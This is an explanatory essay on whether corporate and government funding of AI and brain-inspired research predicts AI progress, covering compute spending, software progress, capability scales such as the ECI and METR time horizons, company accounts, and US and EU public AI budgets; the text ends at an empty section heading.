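# Government and corporate funding of AI and brain-inspired research, and whether it predicts progress

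## How funding could drive AI progress, and what it would mean to predict it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing a program or proving a theorem. Companies and governments have spent very large sums on it, and smaller sums on brain research and on computers that imitate the brain. Many people treat this spending as a sign of how fast advanced AI will come. They argue that money buys computing power ("compute"), data and skilled people, and that more of these produce more capable systems.

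If the argument is right, it is very useful for forecasting, because companies plan their spending years ahead. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending up to 2030 to forecast what AI systems will be able to do. But such a forecast depends on every link between the budget and the finished system, and some of those links are weak.

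### Two routes to a capable machine

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. The name comes from biology because each unit adds up weighted signals from other units, roughly as a nerve cell does, though the likeness does not go much further.

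Some organizations have funded brain research as a route to AI. Researchers map the brain's cells and connections, record its activity, simulate it on large computers, or build neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another). Evolution has already produced intelligence in the brain, and the hope is that understanding the brain, or copying it closely enough, will make it possible to build an intelligent machine.

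Other funders have paid to enlarge trained neural networks. Engineers take a fairly simple design, make it bigger, give it more data and let training find the solution. Nobody has to understand how a brain does the task, or even how the finished network does it.

The effect of funding is harder to predict for brain research than for enlarging neural networks. A brain programme can meet all its scientific goals and still produce nothing an AI engineer can use, because turning a map of the brain into a working method takes an insight, and nobody knows how much money that would require. Enlarging a network is closer to ordinary engineering. Researchers can fit a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or compute, and use it to estimate how much a larger network will improve before they train it. The two routes are still connected, since brain research may give network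 designers ideas and a neuromorphic chip can run a trained network.

### What the money buys

The best-known products of the second route are language models, neural networks that process and produce text. Their training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model reads an enormous body of text and learns to predict each fragment from the text before it. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. It is less suited to tasks like choosing the next research question, because people cannot say exactly what counts as a good choice, or must wait a long time to find out, as Newsroom America noted in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Inference is running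 a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. A frontier model is one of the most capable at the time of its release.

All of this takes arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the number of operations used to train one model. It excludes the many trial runs a company does to find out how to train that model. Research compute is training compute plus the compute for experiments, including those trial runs, but not the inference that serves users. Whitfill and colleagues use this broader count because better methods come from experiments.

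A model's quality depends on the methods used to build it as well as on compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain in efficiency. If new methods reach last year's capability with a fifth of the compute, a company that also doubles its training compute has ten times the effective compute, with a factor of five from better methods and a factor of two from more chips.

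The rate of software progress is very uncertain. The estimates that Epoch AI collected range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and the essay's own best estimate is around tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. An interval that wide makes it hard to predict progress from a budget, because compute would account for much of the progress at the low end but could account for little of it at the high end.

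### Where the chain can break

Spending is an unreliable guide to the amount of compute and the number of researchers it buys. A technology company's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, also covers land and buildings, and the chips are used for years, so one year's spending is a poor measure of the compute in use that year. When chips are scarce, their price rises, and higher spending may buy no more operations than before. To convert OpenAI's past spending into FLOP, Whitfill and colleagues had to guess which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them. Similarly, a company that hires a researcher from a rival at a much higher salary raises total spending without increasing the total number of researchers.

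The inputs then have to be used for research. A company can double its stock of chips and use all the new ones for inference, because customers are paying for it. To outsiders, that purchase looks the same as one that doubles research compute.

A newer complication is that AI systems now do part of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists coding agents (programs in which a language model writes and runs code over many steps) among the inputs to AI research, alongside data, human labour and compute. OpenAI estimates that the agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The median researcher's use of them in October came to $2,400 a day at list prices. Money spent on agents buys something between compute and staff, and its quality depends on earlier AI progress, so progress has begun to affect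 what further funding can achieve.

The step from research to a better model is the hardest to price. Ideas spread between companies, so one company's spending can improve a rival's models. Models can also improve without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI's essay describes a recent year in which this happened and gives better data as the likelier explanation.

The last step is from a better model to "advanced AI". Researchers judge models mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark can distinguish between models only while their scores are neither very low nor nearly perfect. Developers can also train models towards a benchmark, so that scores rise faster than usefulness. Benchmarks also favour work that a machine can grade. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged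 none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive therefore needs a threshold on some scale and a reason to believe that the scale measures what people mean by "advanced AI".

### Two scales for capability

Two scales do most of this work at present. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks, 41 of them in the version that Epoch AI described in mid-2026, into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the method. They suppose that every model has a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and that

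score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores climb from there. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the fit can compare even two models that have no test in common, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

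The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Epoch AI also publishes the underlying benchmark scores. GPT-4, at about 126 points, solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% of a mock version of the AIME, a hard American math competition. GPT-5, in the setting that defines the 150 mark, solved 87% of the mock AIME and 25% of the much harder FrontierMath.

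*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses an AI agent's capability in human working time. METR has skilled professionals do a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time, and the agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. An hour on this scale is an hour of work for a capable person new to the project, and agents usually finish several times faster. Agents can fail at tasks shorter than their horizon and succeed at longer ones. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion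 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

Both scales are rough measures. In a note on how people misread the time horizon, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a value of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. It also reported that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The time horizon is particularly weak for long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. It added far longer tasks in November 2026. The ECI draws on more varied material, but it has the faults of the benchmarks it combines, and a specialised model can score low despite being excellent at its speciality.

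### Level, pace and cause

"Does spending predict AI progress?" is really three questions, and people slide between them.

One question is about level, meaning whether models built with more compute, data and labour tend to be more capable. Answering it takes little more than a way to rank models, which both scales provide.

Pace is another matter. Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute by a simple equation, in which k and b are numbers to estimate from data:

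capability = k × log(training compute) + b.

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability, whatever the model's starting size. The term b stands for the quality of the software. Each year, capability rises by k times the growth in the logarithm of compute, plus whatever software progress adds to b. A large budget can therefore explain why a model is good, but the contribution of compute to the speed of progress depends on its percentage growth. If a company's largest training run stays the same size from one year to the next, all the improvement has to come from software.

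Any claim about the pace of AI progress also needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no such scale. Evidence from the time horizon partly supports this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. AI may therefore not be improving at a constant rate even when the chart shows a steady line.

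Even with a perfect scale, two quantities that both grow smoothly will match each other closely whether or not they are related, so the informative cases are changes of speed. In November 2026, METR judged that progress at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had sped up, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Outsiders will find this hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

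A good forecast does not show whether funding drives progress, that is, whether progress would have been slower without the money. Investors may spend more because models have improved, or a new method may both improve models and increase willingness to spend. Compute and software also tend to improve together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. Ho and colleagues try to separate them by comparing models of different sizes that share one training recipe, so that only compute varies, but they had usable data for just three such families.

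Whitfill and colleagues go further and make a causal claim about pace. In their model, halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. They assume that compute for experiments is the only input that limits software progress, which leaves out research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. This assumption is defensible if research is limited by a shortage of chips, but they acknowledge that it is contestable. When they add labour as a second input in an appendix, a slowdown in compute alone slows progress less.

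An investor who wants to know when a capability will arrive can use a correlation between funding and progress, as long as it holds. But a government deciding whether to add a billion to its research budget, or to restrict company spending, needs to know what the money causes.

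## Company accounts: what the largest firms spend on AI

Listed companies must publish their spending every quarter, so their accounts are the firmest evidence about AI funding. Since Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, outsiders have also been able to see the costs of a company that does little besides build and sell frontier models. The dollar figures are exact, but working out how much compute researchers used takes several more steps, most of which involve guesswork.

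### Capital expenditure

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are the biggest spenders. The technology site Tom's Hardware put their combined capital expenditure for 2025 at about $410 billion. For 2026, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion and Microsoft $170 billion, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Parent Alphabet Hikes Spending Outlook* (2026), and Meta (2026) expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion. These plans total $715 billion to $740 billion, 74% to 80% more than in 2025.

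The total is a little rough. Microsoft (2026) held its call on the last quarter of its financial year in July, so its yearly figure may not cover the same twelve months as the others. Companies also change their plans. Amazon started the year with a plan to spend $200 billion, and Microsoft recently cut its figure by $5 billion. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet, which spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, would need to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth to meet its plan.

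Capital expenditure is fairly easy to predict a few months ahead. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud and data-centre companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). By the third quarter the four companies and Oracle, another cloud provider, were spending $230 billion, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). If spending did determine progress, forecasters could use projected spending as a good early indicator.

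But some of the growth in spending comes from higher prices. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company raised its spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion mainly because memory chips cost more, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. Memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

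Amazon's plan also covers robots and satellites. But its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion over twelve months, and Amazon (2026) attributes most of that increase to AI.

It is less clear how long spending can keep growing at this rate. Alphabet's third-quarter capital expenditure was 121% of the cash its operations brought in, and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of debt. According to Understanding AI, Amazon, Meta and Oracle also spend more than their operations bring in. Analysts expect the five companies to together spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, but that now depends on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds quickly. Alphabet's shares fell 12% the day after it reported these results, their worst day ever.

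### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for compute

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. They rent it, mostly from cloud companies, and rent is a running cost, so it does not appear as capital expenditure. Adding their rent to the cloud companies' capital expenditure would count the same chips twice, because Amazon, for example, buys chips that Anthropic then rents.

OpenAI has not published full accounts. Press reports put its spending on cloud compute at $16 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

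According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI puts the growth at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. The quarterly figure is consistent with press reports on Anthropic's IPO filings. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that its compute costs for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%. That implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion, which leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

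Higher prices also explain part of the rise here. Customers wanted more than Anthropic's capacity could supply, so it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at a much higher price than in its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

The money these companies raise and their net losses don't measure their spending on AI, though people often quote them as if they did. OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $95 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Understanding AI, but Anthropic still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of that to a rise in the value of notes that investors can swap for shares. The notes gained value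 because Anthropic did, and none of that $72.4 billion was spent on compute.

The largest figures are multi-year commitments. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute, but only about $70 billion is due within twelve months. Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments that extend past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That is more than five times what it plans to invest this year.

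Some of these contracts are also much firmer than others. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its contract with SpaceX is worth up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 either side can end it on 90 days' notice, as Tom's Hardware reports. The $70 billion is more useful than the $895 billion for forecasting next year's compute. It is about 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending, which is fast growth, but far less than one would expect from the $895 billion.

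### How much reaches the leading labs

The largest spenders use much of their computing capacity for work other than AI research. Google says that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents computers to outside customers and runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Meta uses many of its chips for recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts and adverts people see. Epoch AI reports that outside estimates for mid-2025 split Meta's compute about evenly between recommenders and frontier AI. Meta (2026) attributed the increase in its first spending plan for the year to both its AI lab and its core business.

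Epoch AI concluded that five labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The calculation depends on a guess about how long chips take to install. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by then, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

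Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives newer estimates for each lab. The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the 16 million but 51% of the 12 million, so "less than half" is likely but not certain. The estimates for individual labs are also uncertain. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips.

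In 2025 OpenAI's compute grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips, because OpenAI took a larger share of that stock. Total capital expenditure was therefore a poor guide to how fast compute was growing at the frontier. The labs' share is still small, but it cannot keep rising this way for long. In an example from Epoch AI, two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year. Within five years they have about 80%. After that they could hardly grow faster than the industry, and total spending would track their compute much more closely.

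A lab must also divide its compute between research and serving customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about equally between the two in 2025, and that research had a larger share in 2024. OpenAI's research compute must therefore have grown more slowly than its total compute.

Anthropic, by contrast, seems to have raised the share of its compute spending that goes to research. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and the staff's own use of Claude accounted for at least $1.2 billion of the $2.33 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.93 billion of $8.95 billion a year later. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% in the later period. Anthropic does not publish the exact split, and its staff's use of Claude is hard to classify because some of it is research and some is ordinary office work. But if the bounds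 are close to the true figures, spending on these three uses grew about fivefold while total compute spending grew less than fourfold.

### Final runs and the rest of research

Only a small part of research compute goes into the final training runs that produce released models. The rest goes into experiments, artificial training data and models that never leave the company. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs.

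One company in one year might be an exception, so Denain and Wu looked for others. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their research compute: $141 million and $216 million respectively, each over about a year. Neither disclosed the cost of its final runs. Denain and Wu estimated that from the number of operations in each released model's training:

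cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Suppose a run takes 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the chips reach a quarter of that speed and cost $2 an hour, the run needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. The exact speed and price are unknown, so the estimate for pretraining allows 15% to 35% of peak speed and $1.50 to $3 an hour. Within those ranges, the same run could cost anywhere from $12 million to $56 million. The analysis therefore used 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain values to measure the spread of results.

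The central estimates are that final training runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost is very uncertain. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the figure to about 12%, but this is too low because the experiments behind those models could not be removed from the total.

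These figures are all shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing operations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while staff fix errors or wait between runs.

Many studies of AI progress use a released model's training compute as the measure of input, since outsiders can often estimate it. If Denain and Wu are right, this measure leaves out most of what the company spent on research, so software progress that came from experiments would appear to have cost nothing.

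The split is also evidence about how much a follower has to spend. A company that learns which ideas worked elsewhere can skip many of the failed experiments, so we would expect followers to put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has reported that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's. Estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, are not enough to settle the question. If followers do save this way, a country's or company's spending will be a poor guide to how good its models are.

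### When better models pay for compute

So far the money has come first and the models afterwards, but a better model also brings in customers, and their payments buy more compute. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 make it possible to look at the timing:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.39 |
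| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | $1.73 |

Anthropic's compute costs were 48% of its revenue in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). The first- and third-quarter costs are calculated by subtraction from the totals for longer periods. Revenue grew 2.4-fold in the second quarter, while compute costs grew only 1.6-fold. In the third, revenue grew 1.5-fold and compute costs 1.8-fold. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if Anthropic used customers' money to pay for compute some months later. The $5 billion of short-term compute supports that interpretation, because Anthropic bought it to meet demand that had already arrived. However, the data cover only three quarters, and some of the third-quarter increase may have come from capacity that Anthropic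 ordered long before.

Anthropic books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it must have ordered much of what it used in the first half of 2026 between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Revenue from customers could not have covered the cost at that time. Anthropic's 2024 revenue was about $400 million, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026). In the first quarter of 2025 it spent two and a half times its revenue on compute, so investors must have paid for most of it. For that generation of hardware, the funding came before the revenue, which is consistent with the simple account of funding.

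In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced $49.7 billion of debt behind the plan, with $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

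To finance the chips, a company that exists only for this deal borrows money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such guarantee and are repaid last, so they get 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt.

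These lenders were betting on revenue that Anthropic did not yet have, and so, indirectly, on better models. Such bets make it harder to tell whether spending causes progress. If investors forecast AI progress well, spending will rise before capability does, even where the spending contributes little. An analyst who checks only which came first would then overestimate the effect of the spending.

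Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments and its revenue have both grown about fivefold since the end of 2025. The commitments rose from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion by the end of June, and annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion by May. Anthropic linked the two in its May funding announcement, which GIC, a Singaporean state investor, published. It described growing demand for Claude, new partnerships with memory makers to help it expand, and a new agreement with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity. Amazon also invested $5 billion in the same funding round, so it is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers.

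Much of the hardware in these contracts will arrive in 2027 or later, so it cannot have helped to build the models of 2026. A study comparing each year's commitments with the same year's models would find a strong correlation, but much of it would arise because models attract money. Comparing each model with the compute its developers had while building it would be better, but the problem would remain because earlier models helped to pay for that compute. The most informative cases would be those where a lab's supply of compute changed for reasons unrelated to its models, such as a delay in finishing a data centre.

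## Public budgets: what the United States and the European Union spend on AI

Government figures are often promises, some much firmer than others, whereas company accounts mostly record money already spent. In the United States, the President requests a sum, Congress appropriates one (often a different one), agencies commit it through grants and contracts, and the Treasury pays the bills, sometimes years later. The European Union has similar stages, but its plans often lead with a less firm figure, the money the EU hopes to "mobilise", which includes private investment that nobody has yet agreed to make. The headline sum in the EU's largest current plan for AI computing is 30 times the EU money now available.

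### Federal AI research in the United States

The main official count comes from NITRD, a programme that coordinates computing research across federal agencies. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026) lists programmes mainly about AI separately from AI work inside other programmes, such as robotics or the analysis of health data. Adding the two gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

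| Agency | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 |
| National Science Foundation | 825 | 890 | 517 |
| Defence, including its research agency DARPA | 806 | 855 | 636 |
| Energy, including nuclear weapons | 468 | 646 | 531 |
| All others | 543 | 536 | 391 |
| Total | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

Even the "actual" column shows budget authority, the amount that Congress allowed agencies to commit, rather than the amount they paid out. Agencies usually pay out a research grant over several years, so some of the 2024 money will still be funding salaries in 2027.

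The 2026 request is a third lower than the 2025 estimate, but the Council notes that agencies tend to invest more than the request in high-priority fields like this one. For example, the Energy Department's part of the request fell by 18%, while the AI funding that Congress enacted rose by 16% in the department's own accounts, from $769 million to $889 million. The department counts more things as AI than NITRD does, so the dollar amounts don't match, but a forecaster who treated the request as the budget would have got the direction of change wrong.

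The count also depends heavily on who is counting. Official figures disagree on whether AI research funding at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, rose or fell between 2024 and the 2026 request. NITRD reports a fall of more than a third, while NSF's own request reports a rise from $636 million to $655 million. I would not put much weight on a trend in federal AI research funding unless it appears in more than one such count.

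The largest funder in the table is a medical agency, the National Institutes of Health, at $1,265 million for 2025. About $976 million of this comes from programmes whose main purpose is something other than AI, and more than half of that $976 million is for large-scale data work. Most of this work probably does little to make general AI models more capable, though it may be very good medical research. The NITRD totals leave out classified programmes, according to Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*, so the true defence figure is higher.

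AI is also a small part of federal research. The NITRD total for AI is about 2% of all federal research and development, which the Congressional Research Service (CRS) puts at $192.2 billion for 2025.

### The Energy Department and the Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy runs national laboratories with some of the world's largest supercomputers. It has requested $1,969 million for AI in fiscal 2027, more than twice what it received in 2026, according to its *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

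The whole increase comes from the $1.2 billion the department requests for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would pay for new supercomputers and for the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched that mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery by combining AI with federal data and laboratory computers. Without the new office, the request would be $769 million, 13% less than in 2026. The White House budget takes the $1.2 billion from funds already provided by the 2021 infrastructure law and assigns it to seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories.

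Something similar happens in the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which funds much of American physics. Its *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $7.14 billion, $1.1 billion less than in 2026. AI would receive almost the same amount as before, about $370 million, but its share of the office's budget would rise from 4.5% to 5.2% because the total shrinks. Using that share to measure effort would therefore wrongly suggest growth.

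Much of the department's AI budget pays for using AI rather than improving it. This includes models of how steel deforms at high temperatures, the search for nuclear-waste sites and software that finds classified information in documents. It also includes purchases of commercial AI tools, which provide revenue for AI companies. The closest thing to general AI research is in the advanced computing programme, with $119 million requested for 2027. It includes work on more efficient training and on hardware. If the supercomputers arrive, they will give government scientists much more compute than the research grants could buy.

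### The $46 billion defence request

The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) requests $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure" in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The plan includes regional computing centres, a core for training models, and containers of computers that troops can use in the field. The request is 11 times what NITRD counted as federal AI research in 2025.

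The department also wants $2.4 billion for classified AI capabilities, $500 million for projects to bring AI into its daily work, and $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them. Much of the drone money buys vehicles, interceptors and logistics, so it would be misleading to add all of this together as AI spending. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes a multi-year effort of $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control. That figure includes the $46 billion, so the $46 billion is not one year's spending.

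Congress has not appropriated the $46 billion. It belongs to a $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass by reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. According to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*, the House Appropriations Committee called this approach "risky and uncoordinated", and senior Republicans also have doubts about it. In November 2026, after the fiscal year had begun, the Senate's defence bill was still a committee draft. The draft would move nearly $69 billion of the package into ordinary appropriations for priorities such as missile defence, munitions and autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The $46 billion still depends on the reconciliation bill.

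The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and has requested $54.6 billion for 2027, but only $1 billion of that request is in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The House committee's bill provides the $1 billion. The Senate draft adds $3 billion for the group, which is a large increase over 2026 but a small fraction of the request.

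### What the EU has, and what it hopes for

The EU pays for AI research mainly through Horizon Europe, its general research programme for 2021–2027. The European Commission, which runs the programme, set a target of spending about €1 billion a year on AI from Horizon Europe and a smaller digital programme combined. National governments also fund their own research, so EU spending is only part of Europe's public spending.

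A separate body, EuroHPC, buys supercomputers with money from the EU and its member states. Its budget for 2021–2027 is around €7 billion, which covers all kinds of scientific computing. Much of this money has already paid for working machines. According to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), JUPITER, a EuroHPC machine in Germany, was in the top ten of the TOP500 list of the world's most powerful supercomputers in November 2026, and a second European machine of its class is due in 2027. The EU also has 19 "AI factories", centres attached to these supercomputers that give companies and researchers computing time and technical help.

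The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, criticized the EU's AI investment in a 2024 report, published before the Commission had chosen any of those 19. The auditors found that the Commission had raised AI research spending from the EU budget but had done little to increase private co-financing. Its investment targets were vague and dated from 2018, it had no proper system for tracking results, and it was unclear how much member states were meant to contribute. The auditors also found that the gap in AI investment between the US and the EU more than doubled between 2018 and 2020.

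Since then the Commission has set much larger targets. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", computing centres large enough to train frontier models. The Commission opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips and that together they would more than double the EU's AI compute.

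The headline figure for the gigafactories is €30 billion. It breaks down as follows:

| Source | Amount | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, first phase | €1 billion | Available |
| EU, second phase | €4 billion | Depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034 |
| Member states | €5 billion | Promise of future orders |
| Private investors | €20 billion | Hoped for |

The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* describes two phases of EU funding. In the first, up to four medium-sized projects can receive €100 million each and up to three larger ones €200 million each, which adds up to €1 billion. The second offers up to €400 million per medium-sized project and €800 million per larger one, or €4 billion in all. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* confirms that only €1 billion is available now,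 because the EU has not yet agreed its next long-term budget.

The member states' €5 billion is a weaker commitment than it looks, because it consists of future orders for computing time and each country decides how much to buy and when. LeMagIT's *Infrastructure d’IA : l’UE lance son projet AI Gigafactories* reports that France, for example, has pledged €100 million by 2027, and only if a project in France wins. A French group that wants to bid estimates that its project will cost €10 billion, and the largest EU grant on offer would cover a tenth of that.

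Private investors would therefore carry most of the risk, and some of them doubt there is enough demand. Fakti.bg, citing another outlet, reports that industry experts say very few companies want to rent compute to train their own models. The rules split capacity equally between training and running models, but the experts estimate that about 30% of demand is for training and 70% for running them. The public contribution also covers only the chips, so the companies would have to pay for buildings, staff and electricity. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but remains wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

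The Commission has also cut the planned public support for the gigafactories from €20 billion to €10 billion and opened the bidding more than half a year late, according to e15's Czech report *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování*. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the deadline for larger sites has moved from 12 November to 30 December, and that bids for medium-sized sites are due by 4 February 2027. Winners would sign contracts in 2027 and have up to 18 months to start operating. Most of this compute is therefore unlikely to affect any model before 2028, and the auditors' complaint about private co-financing will remain unresolved at least until investors sign.

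### How governments change inputs without funding research

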